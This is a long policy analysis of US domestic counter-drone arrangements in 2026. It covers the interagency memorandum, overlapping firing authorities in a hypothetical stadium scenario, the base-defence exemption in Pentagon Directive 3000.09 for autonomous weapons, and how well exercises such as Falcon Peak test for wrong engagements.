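On 9 November 2026 the Pentagon and the departments of Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a memorandum of understanding on testing and deploying counter-drone systems in the United States. The FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems, share any data that show unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If the FAA still wants more protection, it can take its own measures, "including restricting airspace", according to the official statement quoted in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026).

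The statement does not give the FAA power to stop another department from using a system. Its last resort is to keep aircraft away, as it did at El Paso. That protects passengers but disrupts the airport because of a disagreement between departments. An early safety review should make such closures rarer, because the FAA will have seen the data before anybody fires.

Homeland Security's signature is a real improvement on the April laser agreement, because it brings CBP into the process.

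The departments haven't published the memorandum. Liam McKenna, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, said that anyone who wants the text must request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and that officials would then decide how much to release. According to McKenna, the memorandum sets out each department's role and the process for safety assessments, which will eventually produce a list of approved technologies (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*).

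"Roles" might include who decides to fire when two agencies are tracking the same drone, but McKenna did not say so, and everything else he described concerns equipment. A pilot, a police chief or a neighbouring government can't check what the term covers, and a rule they can't read does little to reassure them.

JIATF-401 helps connect these departments but has no firing authority of its own under any of the exemptions. It coordinates policy and purchasing, offers training and runs an online marketplace for counter-drone equipment. It has also asked the intelligence agencies to assess which drone threats are realistic, at home and abroad. At a forum in November, Ross warned police and other buyers that it was easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat". That is good advice for base commanders too, though it is slightly at odds with his earlier remark about unauthorised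 flights.

In *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026), Michael Torphy, who runs the FBI's drone programme, and other officials said that their agencies faced similar threats. A colleague, Bryan Stevens, said that counter-drone work sits "at the seam between military capability and civilian authority". The officials are working towards a national surveillance network for drones. Military and civilian agencies could use such a network to share what they already know, provided that it carries identities as well as positions.

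### A drone leaves the stadium

Suppose a small drone appears over a football stadium 6 km from a military base, with an airport on the far side of the base. Its owner has lost contact with it, and it is drifting towards the base at 36 km/h, so it will arrive in ten minutes. The police have an approved plan for the match, a jammer and one certified operator. (The place is invented.)

| Where the drone is | Who may decide | Whose rules apply | Who must be told |
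|---|---|---|---|
| Over the stadium | The police operator, or a federal team protecting the match | The July rule for police; the department's own policy for a federal team | Air traffic control, within five minutes of police switching on the jammer |
| Between the stadium and the base | Police, a federal team or the base commander | Each decision-maker's own | As above for police; the FAA, under whatever the base has arranged |
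| Close to the base | The base commander, if the base is covered | Section 130i, the December guidance and the base's procedures | The FAA, under the same arrangement |
| Past the base, near the airport | A federal team or certified airport police; the commander only if the drone still threatens the base | Each decision-maker's own | Air traffic control, which can hold back aircraft |

If police stop the drone, they must also notify Justice and Homeland Security within 48 hours.

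The police operator checks whether the drone over the stadium is a credible threat. It is in closed airspace and ignoring warnings, which both suggest a threat. But it carries nothing unusual, and jamming it might drop it on the crowd, so the operator waits. Waiting is a good decision for the people in the stands, but it lets the drone continue towards the base.

If an FBI or Homeland Security team is protecting the match, it may make this decision instead, because the July rule doesn't apply to federal agencies. The rule also doesn't apply to local officers whom the FBI has deputised for one of its counter-drone task forces, so the same police officer could work under different rules at different matches.

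In the second stage, three authorities overlap. Police can still act if the drone endangers people below, although their case is weaker if it is leaving the stadium. A federal team can act to protect the public. Because the fence-line limit no longer applies, the base commander may also act if the drone threatens the base. No published document establishes which of them acts first.

Police can freely tell the base where a drone is if the position came from radar or a camera, because that isn't an intercepted communication. If they instead intercept the control link and trace the take-off point to a car park full of fans, that location would be extremely useful to the base, but privacy limits apply to sharing it. Police may disclose it for certain purposes, such as investigating a crime, and an illegal flight over a stadium probably qualifies. But an officer with a few minutes to decide may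 not be sure, and whether police can call the base directly depends on local planning.

Air traffic control might not hear about the jammer until the fifth minute, when the drone has covered 3 km. An airliner landing at 250 km/h covers about 21 km in that time. Earlier coordination with the FAA should prevent the worst outcomes, since controllers will know that police might use a jammer during the match.

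Near the base, the commander's crew see an unauthorised drone with a camera heading towards them and not responding to warnings. If nobody has called them, they know less about it than the police knew ten minutes earlier. They may lawfully decide to destroy it, but the airport is close, so a jammer or an interceptor could affect an aircraft on approach. Even if each agency follows its own rules correctly, the crew could still destroy a fan's lost drone over the approach to the runway.

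If these exemptions don't cover a base, its commander may have to let a drone pass, leaving the airport to deal with it. The exemptions don't let the FAA stop the drone either, so its controllers can only redirect other aircraft away from it.

### Shared rules of engagement, or only coordination

These pieces amount only to coordination, because the agencies have no common answer on when, where or against what they may use force.

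The rules differ widely depending on who is guarding the site. Suppose a drone with a camera hovers above a car park 500 metres outside a protected site and ignores a warning. Soldiers guarding a covered base could treat it as a threat and, if force was necessary, destroy it. Police guarding a power station would have to explain what danger the drone posed at that moment and show that debris falling on the car park was the smaller risk. They could treat surveillance as a threat only if the law protected that site from it. Officers from Homeland Security or Justice would follow their own department's policy, and guards at a nuclear laboratory would use the Energy Department's definition of a threat.

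The agencies mostly share equipment and information. Five departments now have a common process for safety reviews, police must choose from federally approved technology, and federal agencies may exchange tracking data. These arrangements make it less likely that a laser will dazzle a pilot or that a jammer will interfere with an airliner's instruments. Like the April laser agreement, they do much less to prevent misidentification.

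The case for calling the arrangement shared rules of engagement depends on documents the public can't see. The November memorandum may say more about firing than its signatories have revealed. Armed forces normally keep such rules secret so that opponents can't exploit them, which is a fair reason to withhold the exact conditions under which a base will fire, but not to withhold which agency has the final say.

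Identical thresholds would also be a mistake, because a drone carrying phones into a prison and one circling a nuclear weapons store deserve different responses. The FBI's director said that agencies had seized more than 700 drones during the 2026 football World Cup, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force* (2026). Careless fans probably flew most of them, and applying a military threshold to that many drones could have done a lot of damage.

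The agencies could keep their own thresholds and still agree on how to handle a drone that passes from one agency's zone to another's. They would need a rule for which agency decides in areas where their zones overlap. They would also need to require each agency to share what it knows about a drone's owner before the next agency fires, which would have helped at Fort Hancock.

Congress has already provided a place to negotiate this. Section 130i requires the Pentagon, the Attorney General and the FAA to set up an executive committee that meets at least three times a year. It exists to exchange "views, information, and advice", so it can't give orders. Homeland Security, whose border agency was involved in both February incidents, is not a founding member, although the committee may invite others.

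Section 130i also requires the Pentagon to publish regular reports on its use of these powers, including whether it destroyed each drone "properly or improperly". Those reports could provide a count of mistaken shots, which the debate badly lacks.

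## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its exemption for base defence

Unlike the July rule for police, the federal laws that let soldiers or border officers stop a drone leave open whether a person must select the target. The Pentagon addresses that question for the armed forces in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy it first issued in 2012. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 version as the first major update since then. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public one in early December.

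The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon that selects its own targets, once before development and again before troops use it. Weapons that defend bases against fast or massed attacks are exempt from both approvals, and an automatic counter-drone interceptor could well qualify.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target, which is also the difference between Patriot's two modes. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

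A specific target group has to be a particular set of objects, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of aircraft. An operator who sends interceptors against six drones visible on the radar is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, but one who tells the same interceptors to attack any Shahed that appears before dawn is letting them select the targets.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must choose the target, but software may find, track and identify objects, alert the operator to them, decide when to fire and steer the interceptor. Weapons that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. That is easier over an empty training range than over a city, where a police helicopter may fly into the seeker's view.

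The directive also defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This is close to a wrong engagement, though the CBP drone at Fort Hancock does not fit the definition neatly, because the soldiers meant to hit that drone but were wrong about whose it was. Developers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive sets no numerical limit, and a level of risk that is acceptable in a desert war may be too high beside a commercial airport.

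### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

Pentagon officials have repeatedly misstated what the directive requires. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. Gregory Allen wrote that Pelini "is simply wrong" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), a commentary for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Four years later, a Pentagon official said much the same as Pelini, telling reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to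 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A former official whose office rewrote the directive complained in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

The reviewers consider human judgement in the "planning and employment" of a weapon, which suggests that a commander can exercise that judgement well before the shot. A base commander might do so by switching on an automatic mode for an hour after a warning. That may be enough in a war zone with no civil traffic, but at home the commander can't know in advance which hobby drones or light aircraft will turn up during that hour.

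The directive's other design rules are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Its controls must clearly show the system's status, and what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. Both rules on controls address faults that contributed to earlier shootdowns. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 seems not to have expected the system to fire, and the Gettysburg's watch team didn't know that their identification equipment was down.

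### Testing and the two senior reviews

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic testing, whether or not they need senior approval. Engineers check the hardware and software, testers look for unexpected behaviour, and military users try the weapon in conditions like those they will face. Changes made after the first operational tests also need testing to make sure they haven't weakened important safety features.

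Realistic test conditions for a domestic base would include birds, balloons, hobby drones and a light aircraft with a failed transponder. The directive mentions jamming, decoys and adversaries who adapt, but not civil air traffic. Testers could follow it and still learn little about how a weapon behaves near an airport.

The senior reviews come on top of this testing. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They verify seven points each time:

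| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows it | Controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within intended limits | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | Design and planned use account for the risk | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
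| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance and show that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate |
| Controls | No separate check | Operators can readily understand them |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The Deputy Defense Secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

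It is hard to tell how demanding the reviews are in practice. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process under the 2012 version. Allen took this as proof that the process was rigorous, but developers may also have avoided it by keeping a person in charge of selecting targets or by using an exemption. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

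### Which weapons are exempt

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts weapons from both senior reviews if the Pentagon intends to use them in one of these ways:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people, in local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". They must be protecting installations with personnel, or vehicles, ships or aircraft with people aboard.
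- Operator-supervised weapons that engage objects to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, in line with a separate Pentagon directive on non-lethal weapons.

A weapon that destroys drones over a base has to meet every condition in the second item. An automatic jammer qualifies much more easily under the last item, which does not require a supervisor, a base or an attack. The Pentagon could therefore field, without senior review, a jammer that chose its own targets, although jamming can interfere with the satellite navigation of aircraft overhead. It is less clear whether a microwave weapon would qualify, because the directive doesn't define "non-lethal" or "non-kinetic".

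Even when a weapon is exempt, soldiers need legal authority under section 130i or another law to fire it, and they must follow their rules for the use of force.

Exempt weapons must still meet most of the directive's other requirements. Designers must allow for human judgement, and developers must test the weapon and get a legal review. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. Procurement officials are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Once it is in use, the senior military commanders responsible for each region must ensure that nobody uses or modifies it outside the exemption without approval.

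The exemption removes the review by three officials who did not develop the weapon. It also removes the only explicit requirement to verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Testing addresses many of the same risks, since it is meant to reduce unintended engagements. But a test team measures how a weapon performs under the conditions the team is given, while senior reviewers can object to those conditions, for example because the base lies under an airport approach.

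### Hard cases

The table shows how the exemption applies to an interceptor that selects and destroys its own targets under an operator's supervision. An automatic jammer that met the rules for non-lethal systems would not need senior review in any row.

| Situation | Is senior review needed? | Wording that matters |
|---|---|---|
| One slow drone over a base | Yes, if the drone is only filming; unclear if it is attacking | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" |
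| Interceptor several miles from the base | No, if the defence is still "local" | "Not co-located with the installation" |
| Unstaffed power station | Yes | "Installations with personnel" |
| Stretch of border with no installation | Yes, except to protect crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed ones | "Static defense of installations" |
| Small crewed aircraft misread as a drone | Probably not; the exemption depends on intended use | "Intended to be used" |
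| Software changed after approval | Only if the change is substantial or takes the weapon outside its exemption | "Substantially differ" |

A single drone is not a saturation attack, so the first case depends on "time-critical", which the directive does not define. A drone that arrives 72 seconds after detection would surely qualify. The lost drone in the stadium example needed ten minutes to reach the base, which is long enough to telephone the police. However, if the crew spends nine of those minutes trying to identify the drone, the decision becomes time-critical in the last minute. If delay by the defenders counts, almost any drone can eventually meet the test.

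The word "attacks" limits the exemption more firmly. The Pentagon's December 2025 guidance lets a base commander treat filming as a threat, but filming a base isn't an attack on it. A commander who ran an interceptor in automatic mode against camera drones would therefore need senior approval, while one who had an operator select each drone would have a much stronger case for not needing it. This assumes that somebody can tell camera drones from attacking ones, and in automatic mode the weapon itself would have to do that.

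Distance from the base matters less, because the exemption expressly covers a networked defence in which the weapon is somewhere else. This makes sense because an interceptor placed farther out can meet a drone before it reaches the base. The defence must still be "local", but the directive gives no distance. A Merops crew 15 km from a base, using the system's full 20 km range, could hit a target 35 km from the base. It would be hard to call that local, particularly if the interceptor flew over a town on the way.

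The exemption does not cover an unstaffed power station because there are no personnel there to protect. In the United States, this problem is more likely to arise at an unattended military radar site, since section 130i does not normally let soldiers defend civilian power stations. A few guards might be enough to bring a site under the exemption, because the directive sets no minimum number. The distinction between people and property is sensible, but the Pentagon applies it unevenly. An automatic weapon can defend an uncrewed boat on operations without senior review but would need that review to defend an empty building.

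A line of automatic interceptors along open country at the border would need senior review. The under secretary for policy could be most useful there, because an interceptor or its debris might land in another country. But the exemption depends on what the weapon protects, not what lies nearby. Fort Bliss is a staffed base beside El Paso, so a weapon defending it against a fast attack could be fielded without that review, even though the base is close to Mexico.

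If an interceptor mistook a small crewed aircraft for a drone, that would be an unintended engagement, but the weapon would probably stay exempt because the exemption depends only on which targets the Pentagon intends it to engage. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was also meant to engage missiles, and a review that considered only intended targets would have missed that danger. The senior review's check on non-targets is meant to catch this kind of error, but exempt weapons don't undergo it.

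A counter-drone system needs constant software changes because its catalogue of drones goes out of date and engineers retrain its image-recognition software as new drones appear. Allen warned in the CSIS commentary that requiring a new senior review for every retraining could become an insurmountable barrier. He suggested approving the process for producing training data and testing updates, and listing in advance which new features would trigger another review. The 2023 text instead requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved.

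An exempt weapon has no earlier senior approval to compare an update with. Testers must check important changes, but senior officials get involved only if the new version no longer fits the exemption. Even a small change can matter a great deal. In 2023 NORAD adjusted its radar filters to include slower objects, and within days pilots were shooting at balloons. An engineer could make a similar change to an automatic interceptor without altering its targeting algorithm or official purpose.

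### When another department operates the weapon

The directive binds the Defense Secretary's office, the armed services, the combatant commands and the rest of the Pentagon, but not Homeland Security, Justice, the Energy Department or the police. This is a practical problem because agencies outside the directive can use military weapons. Border officers fired an Army laser near El Paso, although people chose the target and the weapon would probably have been exempt anyway.

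The Pentagon would still have duties under the directive if it lent a weapon to border officers, because it would have designed, tested and bought the weapon under those rules. The definition of fielding also includes making a weapon "available for" operational use, which arguably covers lending it for that purpose. If an automatic interceptor needed senior review, the Pentagon should therefore complete the review before lending it.

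The directive has a paragraph on transferring weapons to other countries but none on lending them to other US departments. A military commander must keep an automatic weapon within its approved use, but a Homeland Security supervisor who borrows one has no such duty under the directive. An agency could move an interceptor from a staffed base to an empty stretch of border, where the exemption would no longer apply, and the three officials might never hear of it.

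Soldiers who stayed with the weapon would still have to follow the directive, but it would be unclear how far they could overrule the officers using it. A loan agreement could settle this by requiring the borrower to train its operators, keep to the approved uses and report any software change. If another department bought the same interceptor from the manufacturer, the directive wouldn't apply.

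Rules on human control would then depend on who was operating the system. Police could not let a machine give the command, the Army could if the weapon met the directive's conditions, and Homeland Security officers would follow their department's policy.

### The update that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Defense Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that.

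Three months after the deadline, no new text appears to be public. The Pentagon published the 2023 version, but it might have issued an update without releasing it, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Until a new version is released, outsiders can analyse only the 2023 wording.

The memorandum does not mention the base-defence exemption and gives little indication of what will happen to it. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who considered senior review such a barrier could use that phrase to widen the exemption. But it also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. That requirement would support a stricter rule on aborting interceptors in flight.

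Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to object to a rushed update. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, because an ally might then restrict or expel US forces. The same method could work in the United States, where someone who wanted to embarrass a base near an airport could fly cheap drones towards it until its automatic defence made a mistake. Gallego asked for answers within two weeks, including whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

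The Pentagon is also planning a new command for autonomous warfare, which is due to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons and certifying operators. If the new command develops its own weapons, the Pentagon will need to give it the same responsibilities.

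The order also followed a dispute over who could limit the military's use of AI. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NSPM-11 then required agencies to ensure that no company could block the use of an AI system their missions depended on. This weakened an outside check on the Pentagon, so its internal rules matter more, at least until Congress decides on the autonomous-weapons rules a Senate committee has approved.

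### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The planned update has revived an argument about what an autonomous weapon is. Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

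Their argument fits counter-drone defence well. A base might buy radars from one company, interceptors from another and command software from a third. The interceptor's manufacturer could truthfully describe it as a machine that flies only at assigned targets, and the software company could describe its product as a display and planning tool. Once connected, these systems might select and destroy a drone with nobody involved.

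The existing definition can probably handle this if reviewers treat the connected equipment as one weapon system. The interceptor is semi-autonomous only if an operator selected its target, and command software is not an operator. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a company has some room to argue that its software is not covered. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update short of a complete rewrite. Adding a sentence that defines targeting software as part of the weapon would be such an update.

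A wider definition would not by itself put more base defences through senior review. Software that commanded interceptors over a staffed base would count as part of an autonomous weapon, and could then fall under the same exemption as the interceptors. Bondar and Mande also want the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy sooner, because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine.

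The directive's distinctions are also weak where an operator technically selects targets but has little time to think. If software shows one red symbol and a button marked "engage", the weapon counts as semi-autonomous because the operator has to press the button. The distinction is still worth keeping, because requiring approval prevents many of the mistaken shots that a veto lets through. But for defending a staffed base against a fast attack, the directive exempts both approval and veto systems from senior review.

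### Arguments for and against the exemption

The case for the exemption rests mainly on speed. Suppose, as in the earlier Merops example, that drones approach at 100 km/h and interceptors have to meet them at least 1 km from the base. Suppose also that one operator needs eight seconds to approve each target, a figure invented for illustration. If the base detects the drones at 2 km, the operator has 23 seconds and can approve two of them. If ten drones attacked, eight would get past the operator. An automatic mode might stop most of them, so the people on the base would have good reason to want it.

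Better sensors give the operator more time. If radar detects the same swarm at 9.7 km, the operator has about 300 seconds, enough for 37 approvals. An operator who waits to see each drone through an ordinary camera, with a range of 3.2 km, has 66 seconds, enough for eight. A base with good radar and clear sight lines may therefore need an automatic mode only against a large or very fast attack, and a second operator might be cheaper.

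Supporters can also point out that, according to Allen, dozens of armed forces already use autonomous missile defences and other governments broadly accept them. A full senior review for each new version could delay a defence against a threat that changes every few months. Pelini's mistake also suggests that an office may fail to develop a defence that troops need if it wrongly believes automation is forbidden.

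But most of that experience comes from ships at sea and bases in war zones, where there are fewer hobby drones and a missile that gets through can kill many people. Even there, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The exemption uses the same words for a base under rocket fire and one in a Texas suburb. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the whole directive an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons.

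Critics also object that no senior policy official has to consider an exempt weapon. An engineer can measure how often software mistakes a balloon for a drone, but judging how Mexico would respond to an interceptor that landed in Ciudad Juárez requires someone like the under secretary for policy. But none of the points in either review mentions foreign governments, borders or escalation, so an official could complete both without considering them. Ending the exemption would help with escalation only if the Pentagon also added that subject to the review.

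The supervision requirement offers some protection if the Pentagon applies it strictly. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that people can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An interceptor that flies for 13 seconds and cannot be recalled hardly meets that standard over a busy airport, unless the operator gets a clear warning before launch. On this reading, a weapon that leaves the operator no time to veto an engagement is not operator-supervised and would need senior review.

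The argument for speed is strong against a swarm but weak against a lone drone over a peaceful base. A reasonable compromise would keep the exemption for war zones and require one senior review of each type of weapon before anyone used its automatic mode in domestic civil airspace. The Pentagon could complete that review before an emergency, and the Deputy Secretary could still waive it during one. For now, JIATF-401 states in its handbook that people, not AI, counter drones. This is stricter than the directive, but the task force can rewrite its handbook without asking any of the three officials.

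## Falcon Peak and the use of exercises and red teams

The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. For an automatic interceptor on a staffed base, testing is therefore the main check before anyone switches it on. Northcom has run a series of large counter-drone trials called Falcon Peak since October 2024. The fourth, Falcon Peak 26.2, ended in late September 2026 at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test range in Arizona. It was a useful trial of equipment, but the public accounts offer little evidence on whether a crew or its software would fire at the wrong target.

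### Three lanes in the desert

Vincent (2026) reported in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that Northcom divided the trials into three lanes, one for drones that intercept other drones, one for shotgun-type weapons and one for sensors. Robert Fletcher, who leads the range's sensor team, said that at least 20 vendors took part, with 15 to 30 opportunities to make an intercept. He presumably meant 15 to 30 for each vendor with something to fire.

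This was the first Falcon Peak to focus on the Mexican border. Northcom spokesperson Becky Farmer said that cartels use drones there for smuggling and watching US troops, and that Yuma's terrain resembles much of the border. The targets were small drones in the Pentagon's Groups 1 and 2, which weigh up to 55 pounds, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Begins Falcon Peak Counter-Drone Experiment With Focus On Southern Border*.

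Blake (2026) reports in *US Army tests counter-drone tech at Mexican border* that soldiers watched companies demonstrate their products, including Bullfrog, an automated machine gun made by Allen Control Systems. Neither Blake nor Vincent reports whether a person selected each target.

Some figures from the event describe real operations on the border, not test results. *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG* (Emery, 2026) listed 378 detections, 75 turn-backs, 12 engagements and one captured drone over the previous month. A general from the military's border task force gave Blake the same figure, 378, for drone incursions in 30 days. If the counts are comparable, soldiers used force against about 3% of the drones they detected. The military also said it had shot down 11 cartel drones with lasers since August. The "cartel" label deserves some caution, because CBP also thought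 it was firing at a cartel drone near El Paso in February.

### Lattice as the common command system

Each vendor had to connect its equipment to Lattice, command software from the defence company Anduril that took in sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data. At earlier trials a customer might bring its own copy, Fletcher said, but this time the test range ran the software. JIATF-401 had already chosen Lattice for counter-drone units under an $87 million contract. Colonel Tony Lindh, who handles the task force's purchasing, had described command and control as "the biggest gap" in operations, according to the transcript *Joint Interagency Task Force* (Wright, 2026).

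With a common system, a base could replace a radar without rewriting the software for its interceptors, and agencies that used Lattice could see each other's tracks. Such a system would have helped at Fort Hancock, provided CBP had also entered its own drone as friendly.

The drawback of a shared track is that if Lattice gives a light aircraft the identity of a nearby drone, every connected screen will show the same mistake. Several crews will then agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The Patriot crews who shot down an F/A-18 in 2003 became more confident in much this way. An operator therefore needs at least one view that doesn't depend on the shared track, such as a live camera picture.

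Connecting equipment also creates combinations that need testing. If eight of the 20 vendors had brought sensors and twelve had brought interceptors (an invented split), there would have been 96 sensor-interceptor pairs, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. If one radar sends its reports half a second late, a drone flying at 100 km/h is 14 metres from where the screen shows it, which is enough for two drones passing close together to be mistaken for each other.

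Vincent describes Lattice as the standard against which the organisers measured the vendors' equipment. That works for checking whether a product connects properly, but to find Lattice's own errors, scorers need a separate record of where everything was, for example from satellite-navigation loggers on the target drones. The range may well have had such a record.

### The other trials

The next Falcon Peak will be in a city, Vincent (2026) reported in *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*. Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, Northcom's director of operations, said it would concentrate on collateral damage, but he did not give a date or name the city. He conceded that Yuma had few buildings or radars to cause interference.

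Collateral damage is a sensible priority, but an urban exercise should also count wrong engagements, which are a separate problem. A crew can correctly identify a hostile drone and drop it on a pedestrian, or mistakenly shoot down a television company's camera drone over an empty river.

JIATF-401 is also starting a year-long trial of three lasers and a microwave weapon on US bases, according to *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026). Service members will operate and maintain the weapons. In May the task force named five bases, including Fort Bliss, beside El Paso. In August its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, gave reporters a list of four bases, one of which wasn't on the May list. By October the Pentagon still hadn't announced which base would get which weapon.

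The trial's stated purpose is to find out how the weapons perform, what they cost and what it takes to keep them running. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push* that Ross also wants crews to learn how to use them without disrupting a base's work. These aims are reasonable, but a year on working bases would also be a good chance to count the harmless objects that crews nearly fired at, and the published aims don't include that.

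A shorter laser competition was due to begin by mid-December at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon IDs companies and systems that will participate in high-energy laser ‘shoot-off’* that the Pentagon chose seven teams from 13 applicants. The teams will fire at drones above and below the horizon. Before that, they have to certify their lasers as safe and connect them to the military's command software, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Invites Seven Industry Teams to Directed Energy Shoot-Off at Dugway* (2026). Ross wants successful systems to receive purchase orders immediately, which gives companies a strong incentive to hit drones. They would have an equally strong incentive to avoid hitting anything else only if the judges scored that too.

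Homeland Security ran its own trial in Oklahoma from 3 to 13 November. Its evaluators looked at systems from 11 vendors, including nets, interceptors and directed-energy weapons (Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech at Choctaw Nation Testbed in Oklahoma*, 2026). Their criteria included effectiveness, reliability, setup time and collateral effects. On 12 November Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and other officials discussed technical standards and then watched selected live demonstrations (Newsroom America, *Homeland Security Secretary Mullin Watches Live Drone-Takedown Demos in Oklahoma*, 2026). The department's trials matter more because the Pentagon's directive doesn't bind Homeland Security officers.

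Agencies around Washington spent three nights that month testing whether they could detect and track drones over a large urban area. In *Region to conduct overnight exercise to test drone detection technology* (2026), the Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments told residents not to be alarmed by drones between midnight and 4 a.m. Testing at those hours keeps the public safe, but it also avoids much of the ordinary air traffic that makes identification difficult.

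### Four activities that share the name "testing"

Officials use "test", "demonstration", "experiment" and "exercise" fairly loosely, and several of these events combined more than one. The differences matter when judging whether a system is safe to use.

| Activity | What it can show | Public evidence that US agencies have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology demonstration | Whether equipment can work, often with its makers operating it | Plenty |
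| Operational test | Whether ordinary users can meet a set standard in realistic conditions | Some, with few published results |
| Red-team attack on the system | How somebody could make it fail | Soldiers have flown hostile drones against it |
| Decision exercise | What officials do with incomplete information | Drills on deployment and coordination |

Falcon Peak 26.2 was mainly a technology demonstration, but the organisers also used it to learn how the equipment worked together. Homeland Security's November event was a demonstration with some formal evaluation.

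Operational testing needs the people who will do the job. Ross has said that a base may borrow ten soldiers from a tank unit for six months to run its counter-drone equipment. A company engineer at Yuma will get better results than those soldiers. The year-long laser trial should come closest to a proper operational test, because service members will operate the weapons in daily conditions. UAS Magazine's *JIATF-401 validates next-generation counter-drone technology at Yuma* also described a June 2026 evaluation of the SkyValor system as operational testing. At another exercise that year, evaluators applied JIATF-401's common test standards for the first time and combined instrument data with operators' comments, according to the U.S. Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*.

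Northcom also tested one of its own teams in October 2025, when eleven people took a portable counter-drone kit to Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. They engaged more than 100 targets and qualified for real missions (C-UAS Hub's *USNORTHCOM deploys counter drone team to Minot AFB for certification exercise*), having first seen the equipment about 30 days earlier (Mobility Engineering Technology's *USNORTHCOM's Counter-UAS Fly-Away Kit Achieves Operational Certification*). Qualifying that quickly is impressive, but a month is little time to learn how a system goes wrong.

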